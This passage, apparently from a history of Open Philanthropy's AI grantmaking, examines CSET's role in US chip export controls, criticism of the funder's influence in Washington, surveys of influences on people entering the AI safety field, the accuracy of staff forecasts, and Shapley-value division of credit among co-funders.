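Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought that good advice could greatly affect the results. It also shared former secretary of the navy Richard Danzig's worry that security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. A country with the best technology can still have an accident with it, end up in an arms race that nobody intended, or strike first because it fears losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such dangers much worse.

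The funder did not say directly why it preferred a general technology think tank to one devoted to AI risk, but its reasons are fairly easy to infer. It thought that advice about advanced AI might be premature in 2019, and that early regulation could do harm. An institute focused on catastrophic risk would have had little to offer an official who wanted to know about Chinese drones or visas for engineers. A general think tank that answered such questions well could earn officials' trust before the larger risks became urgent. But much of its research would have little to do with the dangers that most concerned the funder.

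Open Philanthropy also warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Good Ventures records an $8 million grant in January 2021. Matheny left for the White House that March, and Open Philanthropy still added $38.92 million over three years in August. The three grants total $101.9 million, about five times what either FHI or Berkeley's centre received.

CSET said the money would last until 2025. Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new one validated the centre's work. By then the centre had a record and a management team, so it was less risky to continue without Matheny than it would have been to start without him.

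### Reports, data and careers

In its first three years, CSET grew to more than 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports, with help from over 70 student assistants. The White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee cited its work, as did the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018. This record shows that CSET was busy and that people in government read its work. It is weaker evidence of influence, because officials often cite a report to support a decision they have already made.

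CSET is unusually strong at collecting data, often from Chinese sources. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI contracts awarded by the Chinese military and found that newer private suppliers were winning some of them alongside traditional state-owned suppliers. The centre also runs free public tools, including a map of scientific research and a guide to the chip supply chain. Its staff regularly testify to Congress. In 2025 Toner spoke to a House subcommittee about protecting AI companies' trade secrets, and William Hannas, the former CIA specialist, told a Senate committee how China acquires foreign technology.

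The centre also promised to prepare people for government posts, and this is where its effect is easiest to see.

| Person | Work at CSET | Government post | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | Chief executive of RAND, a large policy research institute |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology and alliances | White House, from 2021 | Anthropic |
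| Saif Khan | Computer chips | White House, from 2021 | – |
| Ben Buchanan | Head of the CyberAI project | White House, from 2021, including as special adviser on AI | Johns Hopkins University |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Cyber security | Head of cyber policy at the Pentagon | – |

CSET doesn't deserve equal credit for all five careers. Matheny and Sulmeyer had held important government jobs before they joined and would have been strong candidates for others anyway. Khan is a better example of what the grant made possible, since his reports for CSET made him known as an expert on the chip supply chain.

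### How chip controls work

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of products that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. It defines many of them by technical measurements, such as a chip's speed. The department can announce that it will normally refuse a licence, and it can also restrict sales to a particular buyer or for a particular use, such as designing nuclear weapons. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, it can control goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. The rule matters because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is based in California but has its chips made in Taiwan.

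A government can restrict the chips themselves or the machines that make them. The most important of these machines use light to print a pattern on silicon, a process called *photolithography*. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / A,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, A describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best machines of the older type use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an A of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an A of 0.33, can get down to about 12.

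The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines. A factory without one can still print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps take longer and ruin more chips. A country that can't buy the best machines can therefore make some advanced chips, though at a higher cost and in smaller numbers.

### What CSET's researchers recommended

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines, so Khan wanted the United States to coordinate its export controls with its allies. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China would find it nearly impossible to maintain advanced chip factories if the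 United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell it the equipment.

They were much less keen on restricting chips. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) warned that broad limits on AI chips would backfire if China could still buy the equipment to make its own. He gave the example of TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors, China used its own designs. TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years, and Chinese chip designers gained experience and income that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

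*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) sets out the fullest version of the plan. The United States and its allies would normally refuse to sell China advanced chipmaking equipment, and would keep chips away from China's military, supercomputing centres and surveillance programmes. But they would "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". This would keep China dependent on imported chips, so its suppliers could threaten to cut it off if it used them dangerously.

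These are fairly definite recommendations for an organisation whose *Funding Policy* states, "We do not advocate for policies". The policy does allow researchers to assess which actions would promote security, and CSET does not lobby, but readers could reasonably see little difference between such assessments and advocacy.

### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Companies needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and the foreign direct product rule prevented factories elsewhere from supplying them. The department also restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory, and stopped Americans from helping those factories without permission.

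The limits on equipment were close to what CSET's researchers had recommended, but the limits on chips went considerably further than Khan's 2021 report, because a Chinese shopping website now faced the same limit as a military laboratory. Khan was in the White House by then and helped with the policy, so he may have changed his mind or accepted a compromise.

The limit on chips had a flaw that soon became obvious. It depended on a score, which multiplies the number of calculations a chip performs each second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each. For Nvidia's A100, the score is

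312 × 16 = 4,992.

The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia designed the H800 with a slower connection, so it was legal to sell in China even though its score was about three times the A100's.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
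| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then allowed again under licence that summer |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until the government began to consider individual licences in January 2026 |

The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) quoted the Commerce Department's admission that the reduced chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the department removed the test of connection speed and began to consider a chip's computing power per square millimetre. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek could obtain H800s, and it later used 2,048 of them to train the model that made it famous.

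Buchanan regretted some of these choices in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He would have used the 2023 measure from the start and restricted the fast memory in AI chips sooner. He also discussed a tougher option, using the foreign direct product rule to ban equipment sales to China outright without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree. Those two governments introduced their own controls only in 2023, and Chinese factories bought large amounts of foreign equipment in the meantime.

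### How much did CSET contribute?

Buchanan named five people, including himself, in the small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. At least three of them, Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan, came from CSET. Matheny also worked on technology policy at the White House, but he left four months before the rule came out. Buchanan recalled that few other officials cared much about AI while COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine took most of their attention.

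However, the US government was already moving in this direction. It put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips. American officials had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and ASML's licence to send one there lapsed in mid-2019, months before Khan's first paper appeared.

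Other advisers made similar recommendations. The National Security Commission on AI called in March 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended in a report that the US and its allies deepen controls together. That June, a White House supply chain review also suggested equipment controls, as Global Compliance News (2021) reported. But none of these was fully independent of CSET or its funder. Matheny sat on the commission, which used CSET's research; CNAS also received money from Open Philanthropy; and some former CSET staff were in the White House by the time of the review.

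Even without CSET, the United States would therefore probably have tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. The broad limit on AI chips in October 2022 seems less likely without CSET's former researchers, because most officials became interested in AI only after ChatGPT appeared, less than eight weeks later. If the government had waited until then to start work on the chip rule, the rule might have come a year or so later.

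Even a small share of responsibility for such a policy is a large effect for a research grant. In 2025, Nvidia expected restrictions on a single chip, the H20, to cost it $5.5 billion, about 54 times the total of Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET. Whether the grants did a lot of good or a lot of harm therefore depends mainly on whether the controls were a good idea.

### The case that the controls bought time

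China still makes relatively few advanced AI chips. CSET's summary of Khan's 2019 paper predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years. The prediction has three years left and still looks good. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on sales, describes Chinese production as severely constrained and at least one generation behind.

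A shortage of chips can delay a developer without stopping it. Suppose that leading developers increase their computing power by a factor of 4.2 each year, the rate given in the previous section, and that the controls leave a Chinese company with a third of what it would otherwise have. It will reach any given amount of computing power later by

log 3 / log 4.2 = 0.77 years,

or about nine months. If the controls only halve its computing power, the delay is about six months. Better methods and copying from American models could shorten either delay.

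The measured gap is about that size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The controls probably account for only part of it, because American companies also started earlier and had more money. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, so the controls did hold back at least one strong competitor.

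A lead of several months could make AI safer if American companies used it to be careful. For example, OpenAI lost little of its lead over Chinese rivals when it paused for two weeks in the summer of 2026. However, companies can just as easily use the time to build more powerful models, especially when their nearest competitors are also American. The controls don't slow the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

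### The case that they fed rivalry

Opponents think the controls push China to build an industry that will one day need nothing from the United States. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that the April 2025 restriction on the H20 went too far because American companies need sales abroad to pay for research, and a ban gives Chinese rivals a protected market. A report on The Republic of Agora (2024), a website, made a similar point about equipment, describing how Chinese factories replaced American tools with Chinese or other foreign ones because they no longer trusted American suppliers.

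Flynn had made much the same argument about chips in 2020. But China was spending heavily on its chip industry before the 2022 rule, as Khan's own reports described, so the controls sped up an effort that would have continued anyway.

The US government has since tried allowing sales to China. It restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, but that summer it allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would permit sales of the H200, whose score is nearly seven times the H20's, for a 25% share, and formal rules followed in January 2026. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up purchases of the H200, and Nvidia's forecasts in 2026 still excluded data-centre revenue from China.

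Both sides can find support in Beijing's reluctance. It suggests that the controls had convinced Beijing not to rely on American chips, as critics of the controls had predicted. It also suggests that lifting the controls will not easily restore the dependence that Khan wanted to preserve.

The controls also gave the United States less leverage than their supporters had hoped, because China had chokepoints of its own. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025, after the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other parts. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

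This rivalry is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which wrote in 2019 that it was funding CSET partly to correct officials' excessive concern with technological superiority. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and the chip rule followed three weeks later. Buchanan said in the ChinaTalk interview that his view had always been "maximalist". He also said the controls made sense even without assuming extremely powerful AI, because the same chips help to design nuclear weapons and break codes.

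The case for the equipment controls is stronger than the case for the chip controls. The equipment controls made it harder for China to manufacture advanced chips, as their supporters had predicted, and did less than the chip controls to cut Chinese companies off from the foreign technology they use every day. The evidence on the chip controls is more mixed because their design let powerful chips through for the first year and the policy has changed repeatedly since. Neither kind has yet produced an agreement that makes AI safer, which would have been the best use of the leverage for a funder worried about accidents and arms races.

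### Critics of the funder's influence

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Remco Zwetsloot, a former CSET researcher, had co-founded Horizon with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, summarised the article as showing covert influence across Washington.

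Politico also described the funder's ties to AI companies, including Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and the Anthropic board seat held by Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy. Matheny had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND $15.5 million that spring to spend at Matheny's discretion.

The critics made two main complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias, and that licences for advanced AI would protect the companies already in the lead. Others objected to the lack of openness. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

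Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the organization had no part in choosing or placing the fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He also said that rules for the most powerful models would burden large companies most. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not pursue particular policies. CSET said its research and recommendations were completely independent, and RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. Matheny left the Anthropic trust that December to avoid possible conflicts.

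Raji's complaint fits Horizon and RAND better than CSET, which has written far more about China, chips and the workforce than about extinction. The complaint about openness is stronger. Politico found that Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said it valued a range of views. Horizon's page no longer mentioned the shared interest.

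The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) brought the criticism back to CSET. It reported that Matheny used a law on temporary staff exchanges to bring Buchanan from Georgetown into the White House. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that such appointments let AI companies influence policy from inside government. The article also noted that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and that Anthropic later supported the chip controls.

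Buchanan answered that he had followed all legal and ethics rules, reported only to the president and senior White House staff, and held the same kind of appointment that President Trump's administration had used. The records help his case in one respect, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it continued to pay him, so Open Philanthropy did not pay for his work in the White House.

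The dates are also evidence against the idea that CSET's researchers wanted chip controls to help Anthropic. Khan and Flynn published their recommendations in 2019 and 2020, and Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that computing power mattered more than data, all before Anthropic existed. The article's statement that the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" could also mislead readers. In May 2025 the administration cancelled a later rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips, but the basic controls on China stayed in force.

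One donor's influence is still a reasonable worry, even if everyone involved was honest. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's early money, and so decided which group of experts would be ready when a new administration needed staff. People who doubted that AI would become so powerful, or who wanted closer relations with China, had no comparable institution. The fact that oil companies and arms manufacturers have long funded think tanks in Washington does little to justify this influence.

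### After the first funding period

Murdick stepped down in 2025, and Toner became interim executive director on 2 September. She still held that title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. CSET's new advisory board includes Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, so people now move from government to CSET as well as from CSET to government.

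After a strategic review, Toner chose to do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries, the military's use of AI, and data on scientific progress. She also wanted to expand research on the security and governance of the most advanced AI, the area closest to Open Philanthropy's original concern. In 2025 the centre held a private workshop on AI systems that do AI research. Its recent report *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues, much as Danzig did, that winning an AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit.

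CSET's finances are harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. CSET's 2025 donor list does not include the funder under either its old or new name, though earlier grants may still have been funding the center. Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, an individual donor, each gave $1 million or more, the highest band on the list. The Hewlett Foundation, Eric Schmidt and two others each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Nvidia, whose sales the controls reduced, gave less than $15,000.

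CSET published only these bands, which add up to at least about $2.4 million, though the true total could be much higher. It was still hiring in September 2026, when it advertised for someone to lead its research on national security uses of AI. If CSET has to replace most of Open Philanthropy's money, it may find it harder to choose its own questions and spend years on them, which was the freedom Murdick valued most.

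## Surveys of the field and the funders' own forecasts

Open Philanthropy has surveyed people who work on AI risk and related causes about what drew them to the work, and has checked how well its own staff predict the results of grants. Much of the early money went to institutions that were supposed to attract and train people, and the surveys give some idea of whether they did. Neither the surveys nor the forecast checks can measure what a single grant caused.

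### Who answered the 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were working on, or interested in working on, causes it considered important for the long-run future. Many had chosen AI risk, while others had chosen biosecurity or the growth of the effective altruism movement. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the funder wanted to know which groups, books and programmes had helped these people so that it could make better grants.

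To choose whom to invite to its survey, Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Its rough guideline was that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. It offered each invitee $200, and 90% completed the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours.

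The high response rate doesn't make the sample representative. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the questionnaire asked about, and leaders of MIRI and FHI commented on its design.

Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a confidential weight, its best guess at how much good the person's career would do. One respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with weights of 50. The committee that had advised on the size of MIRI's later grants helped set the weights, so the weighted results partly reflect the funder's existing views about which work matters.

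### How the survey scored influence

Respondents first described, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important things. They could name anything, including a parent or a school. They then rated a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and discussion groups, and chose the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy calculated two scores from the open questions and two from the list.

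One of the scores gave an influence 1 point when it had "slightly helped" someone, 3 when it had "helped" and 10 when it had "helped a lot", with matching negative numbers for hindering. Respondents could give the top rating only three times. Suppose that an institute helped two people a lot, helped four others and slightly hindered one. It would earn

2 × 10 + 4 × 3 − 1 = 31 points.

If one of the two people it helped a lot had a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 1, the total would rise to 71. So a few highly weighted people could change the ranking considerably.

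Seven influences did well on most of the scores: FHI, Bostrom's works, Yudkowsky's works, the philosopher Peter Singer's works, the career advice group 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the forum LessWrong did well on only some.

| Influence | Result in the 2020 survey | Main period of its work or funding |
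|---|---|---|
| FHI | Strong on most scores | Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2017 |
| Nick Bostrom's works | Strong on most scores | *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's works | Strong on most scores | He wrote most of his best-known essays before 2016 |
| OpenAI | Strong on some scores | Open Philanthropy's grant ran from 2017 to 2020 |
| MIRI | On the list, but not named among the leaders | Open Philanthropy funded it from 2016 |
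| Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* | Not named among the leaders | Published in 2019 |
| The centres at Berkeley, Cambridge and Georgetown | Not named among the leaders | Opened between 2012 and 2019 |

Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named FHI among their four most important factors, but this still placed it fifth on the unweighted version of that score.

Rose thought most of the influence the survey recorded had occurred between 2015 and 2018. Open Philanthropy's largest award to FHI came in October 2018, so it can have funded little of the work behind the institute's success in the survey. The results are better evidence of the impact of donors who supported Bostrom and Yudkowsky earlier, including James Martin, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

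The same dates make the survey an unfair test of *Human Compatible* and Georgetown's centre, which had had little time to influence anyone. Open Philanthropy also withheld the lower scores to protect the organisations' reputations, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing grantee did badly or narrowly missed the top group. MIRI probably deserves some of the credit for CFAR's success, because the two ran workshops for newcomers together and Open Philanthropy split the credit for these equally.

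OpenAI scored much better after weighting because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer with increasing the good they would do. The weighted score assumes that working at OpenAI was good for the world, which critics of the 2017 grant deny. The survey took place just before the departures from OpenAI that led to the founding of Anthropic.

### Did a few influences matter far more than the rest?

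Open Philanthropy had thought that a few influences might be more than 100 times as important as the others. Instead, the top-scoring influences earned about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring ones, and none earned more than 10% of the total. This seems to fit poorly with hits-based giving, which relies on a few enormous successes.

However, the evidence against hits is weaker than it looks. The funder chose the 34 influences because it expected them to matter, so most complete failures were never on the list. The scoring also limits how much more one influence can score than another. An institute that inspires someone to prevent a catastrophe gets 10 points from that person, multiplied by a weight that advisers had to guess in advance.

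Personal contact may matter more than the list suggests. When Open Philanthropy included conversations with particular people, those conversations received about 30% of the credit on one score, twice as much as all written works combined. So some of an institute's value may come from bringing people together, which isn't visible in its publications.

### Why people's accounts can mislead

The clearest sign of bias in the survey is Open Philanthropy's own rank, which was first or second when respondents worked from the list but only 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. The staff who ran the survey knew who gave each answer, and many respondents worked in fields where Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Rose and colleagues, who worked for Open Philanthropy, recommended mostly ignoring its rank. They also suspected that people asked whether an organisation had helped them might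 unconsciously answer whether they liked it.

People can also be inconsistent without wanting to please anyone. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% left an organisation, book or group out of their four most important factors but later placed it above one they had included. Open Philanthropy also noted that people may remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

The survey almost entirely missed people whom the field had driven away. If a group drew ten students into AI safety but put off 20 others who would otherwise have joined, it would have made the field smaller, but a survey of people in the field would reach only the ten who were grateful to it.

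Respondents more often reported negative feelings about influences connected with rationalism, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong. These respondents had stayed in the field despite their complaints. People who left might have judged MIRI and its circle more harshly, and including them could make a real difference to the verdict. Open Philanthropy had worried since 2016 that MIRI's manner put off AI researchers.

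Survey rankings of influences depend heavily on who responds. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which anyone in effective altruism could answer, 32% of respondents put the charity evaluator GiveWell among their largest influences, but GiveWell was not among the leaders in Open Philanthropy's survey. Both rankings are valid because they describe different groups, and effective altruists in general are more likely than AI researchers to care about global poverty.

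### The later surveys

The same funder later surveyed employees of AI companies, staff of policy and research organisations, and people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a member of the team that makes these grants, reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation funded by the team among their four most important influences. Respondents answered without a list to choose from, which removes one source of bias. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%.

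The 60% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because respondents could give several answers. If everyone gave four and the 60% each named only one funded programme, those programmes would make up 60% / 4 = 15% of all answers. The result also concerns the team's own programmes for attracting and training people, so it is little evidence about MIRI's mathematics or the board seat at OpenAI.

The writer used the surveys to argue that many people now joining safety organisations would do more good by starting new recruitment and training programmes. That may be true, but the team was measuring the success of its own grants. A commenter disagreed with one of its measures of success and thought it would be good if few recent recruits went to work at AI laboratories. The survey data can't resolve this disagreement because they cover how people entered the field, not whether their later work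 made AI safer.

### How to score a forecast

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* describes how its staff have recorded numerical predictions about their grants since early 2016. They might give a 60% chance that a new centre will hire analysts within three months, or an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew a grant. When a prediction comes due, someone marks it true or false.

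Forecasters are well *calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose five of ten recipients will meet their targets. A forecaster who gives every recipient a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between them.

The *Brier score* also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from events that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25.

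Now suppose that another forecaster gives five of the recipients an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the first group and one of the second meet their targets. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but scores

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

The improvement of 0.09 is called *resolution*. It measures how far the forecaster has separated likely successes from likely failures. Here each group's success rate is 0.3 away from the average of 0.5, and 0.3² = 0.09.

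### How well did the staff predict?

In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 forecasts. Of the 743 with a clear result, 382 came true and 361 did not.

The staff were fairly well calibrated except when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight such forecasts, but that is enough to suggest overconfidence. At least three must have been wrong, and if each event had a 90% chance of happening, that many misses would occur only about 4% of the time.

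The grantmakers' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, about 13% better than saying 50% every time. Their resolution was only 0.037, about the same as dividing recipients' targets into two equal groups, one with a 69% chance of success and the other with 31%. Untrained volunteers in a well-known forecasting tournament did slightly better, scoring 0.21, though on different questions. Prieto pointed out that grantmakers usually spent seconds or minutes on a forecast and might do better with more time.

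The true record could be worse. The person who made a forecast usually decided whether it had come true, and could have chosen easy questions or judged unclear cases generously. Another 487 forecasts, more than a third of those that had reached their date, had not yet been scored. Many concerned grants that Open Philanthropy might renew, so they may differ from the ones it had scored.

Only 13% of the forecasts looked four years or more ahead. These were no less accurate than the others, perhaps because staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard. But the success of the early AI grants depended on distant questions, such as whether MIRI's mathematics would help with systems built decades later, since a centre can make all the hires it promised without improving safety.

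There is a further problem for a funder that looks for hits. If staff give a risky grant a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 1%, the error adds, on average, just

(0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081

to the Brier score. A funder could have an excellent score on its ordinary forecasts and still overestimate its riskiest grants by a factor of ten.

Prieto did not list the grants in the study, so outsiders can't check whether it includes forecasts about MIRI, OpenAI, or the centres at Berkeley, Oxford and Georgetown. Staff did not have to make forecasts for every grant. Open Philanthropy contributed to the 2015 research competition before its staff began to record forecasts, and other donors made several of the grants in this history. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers and its 2017 review of the competition are therefore better evidence about those decisions.

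### What the funder has said since 2024

Alexander Berger's March 2025 letter is the funder's fullest recent comment on its AI record. He called the funder's early view prescient, referring to Karnofsky's 2016 forecast about transformative AI. Karnofsky deserves credit for taking the possibility seriously when few donors did. But the same view motivated the grants to both MIRI and OpenAI, so its accuracy can't show which grant was a good use of money.

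Berger's main regret was that Open Philanthropy had spent too little on technical safety research. It committed roughly $50 million in 2024, but he thought it had moved too slowly. He attributed the delay to the difficulty of hiring senior staff and his disappointment with the earlier research. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that better AI models were making such research more useful, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

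Berger's admission of error is hard to apply to particular grants because he did not say whether he meant MIRI's mathematics, Berkeley's assistance games or the professors' work on robustness. If all three disappointed him, much of the early technical programme fell short of the funder's own expectations, but if he meant mainly MIRI, the rest may have met them.

He had not predicted how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety rules, and he wondered whether avoidable mistakes by safety advocates had contributed to the backlash. Karnofsky had feared something similar in 2016.

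Berger's examples of success came from newer work, such as Epoch AI's research on trends and MATS, a programme that trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year. He did not discuss FHI, although it closed in the year he was reviewing. He mentioned OpenAI's models but not the 2017 grant or the board seat, and he did not consider whether any of the funder's money had sped up AI. The OpenAI grant had been due for a full review since 2020, though an annual letter can't cover every old grant.

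## Dividing the credit among co-funders

Nearly every recipient in this history had several donors, so more than one donor can claim the same success. The counterfactual test credits a donor with the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that donor's money. This works well for a single donor, but when there are several, their shares of the credit often add up to more or less than the whole result.

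### Why the totals come out wrong

Suppose an institute costs $2 million to open and two donors give $1 million each. If it could not have opened without both, each donor can truthfully claim all of the credit, for a total of 200%. If instead each donor would have paid the full $2 million had the other refused, neither donor's gift was necessary, so neither gets any credit.

*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) illustrates the second problem with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it, so by this test neither made a difference. GiveWell illustrated the first problem with an extreme case, in which a charity asks 50 million people for $1 each on condition that all the others give too, so each donor could claim to have raised $50 million with $1.

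If co-funders share credit in proportion to the money each gave, their shares always add up to 100%. But this method gives the same credit for a dollar that kept an institute open as for one that arrived when the institute already had more than it could spend.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and credit each with the difference they make when they join. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average of that difference over every possible order. For contributor i, one of n, it is

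the sum over all groups S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of people in S and v is the value that a group would achieve on its own. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Suppose three donors give $7 million, $2 million and $2 million to a project that needs $9 million. They can join in six orders. The large donor completes the funding in the four orders where it comes second or third. Each small donor completes it in only one, where it comes second after the large donor. The Shapley shares are therefore two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth.

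The table shows how the percentages change if the same donors give the same amounts to a project with different needs.

| Money needed | Counterfactual credit | Shapley credit | Credit by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 0, 0, 0 | 67, 17, 17 | 64, 18, 18 |
| $7m | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 64, 18, 18 |
| $9m | 100, 0, 0 | 67, 17, 17 | 64, 18, 18 |
| $10m | 100, 100, 100 | 33, 33, 33 | 64, 18, 18 |

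At $9 million, the Shapley shares happen to be close to each donor's share of the money. At $10 million, the project needs all three donors, so they share the credit equally even though one gave far more.

Shapley proved that only his rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal credit, people who never make a difference get none, and a person's credit for two separate projects is the sum of their credit for each.

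### The 2015 competition

Elon Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million paid for 37 projects in the Future of Life Institute's competition, about eight of which depended on Open Philanthropy's money. If we assume for simplicity that every project was worth the same and that Open Philanthropy would not have held a competition by itself, Musk alone would have funded about 29 projects, Open Philanthropy alone none, and the two together 37.

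| Rule | Musk | Open Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 37 projects (100%) | 8 projects (22%) | 122% |
| Shapley | 33 projects (89%) | 4 projects (11%) | 100% |
| Money | 83% | 17% | 100% |

Musk's Shapley figure is 33, the average of 29 if he joins first and 37 if he joins second. All of these figures may be slightly too high, because Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

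Open Philanthropy's Shapley share also depends on whether Musk was necessary. It doubles to 22% if Open Philanthropy would have paid for its eight projects without him. Open Philanthropy was already looking into AI, and according to GiveWell it paused that work when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference. But it concluded that AI risk might justify a full-time member of staff only after working on the competition, so it seems unlikely that it would have made similar grants in 2015 without Musk.

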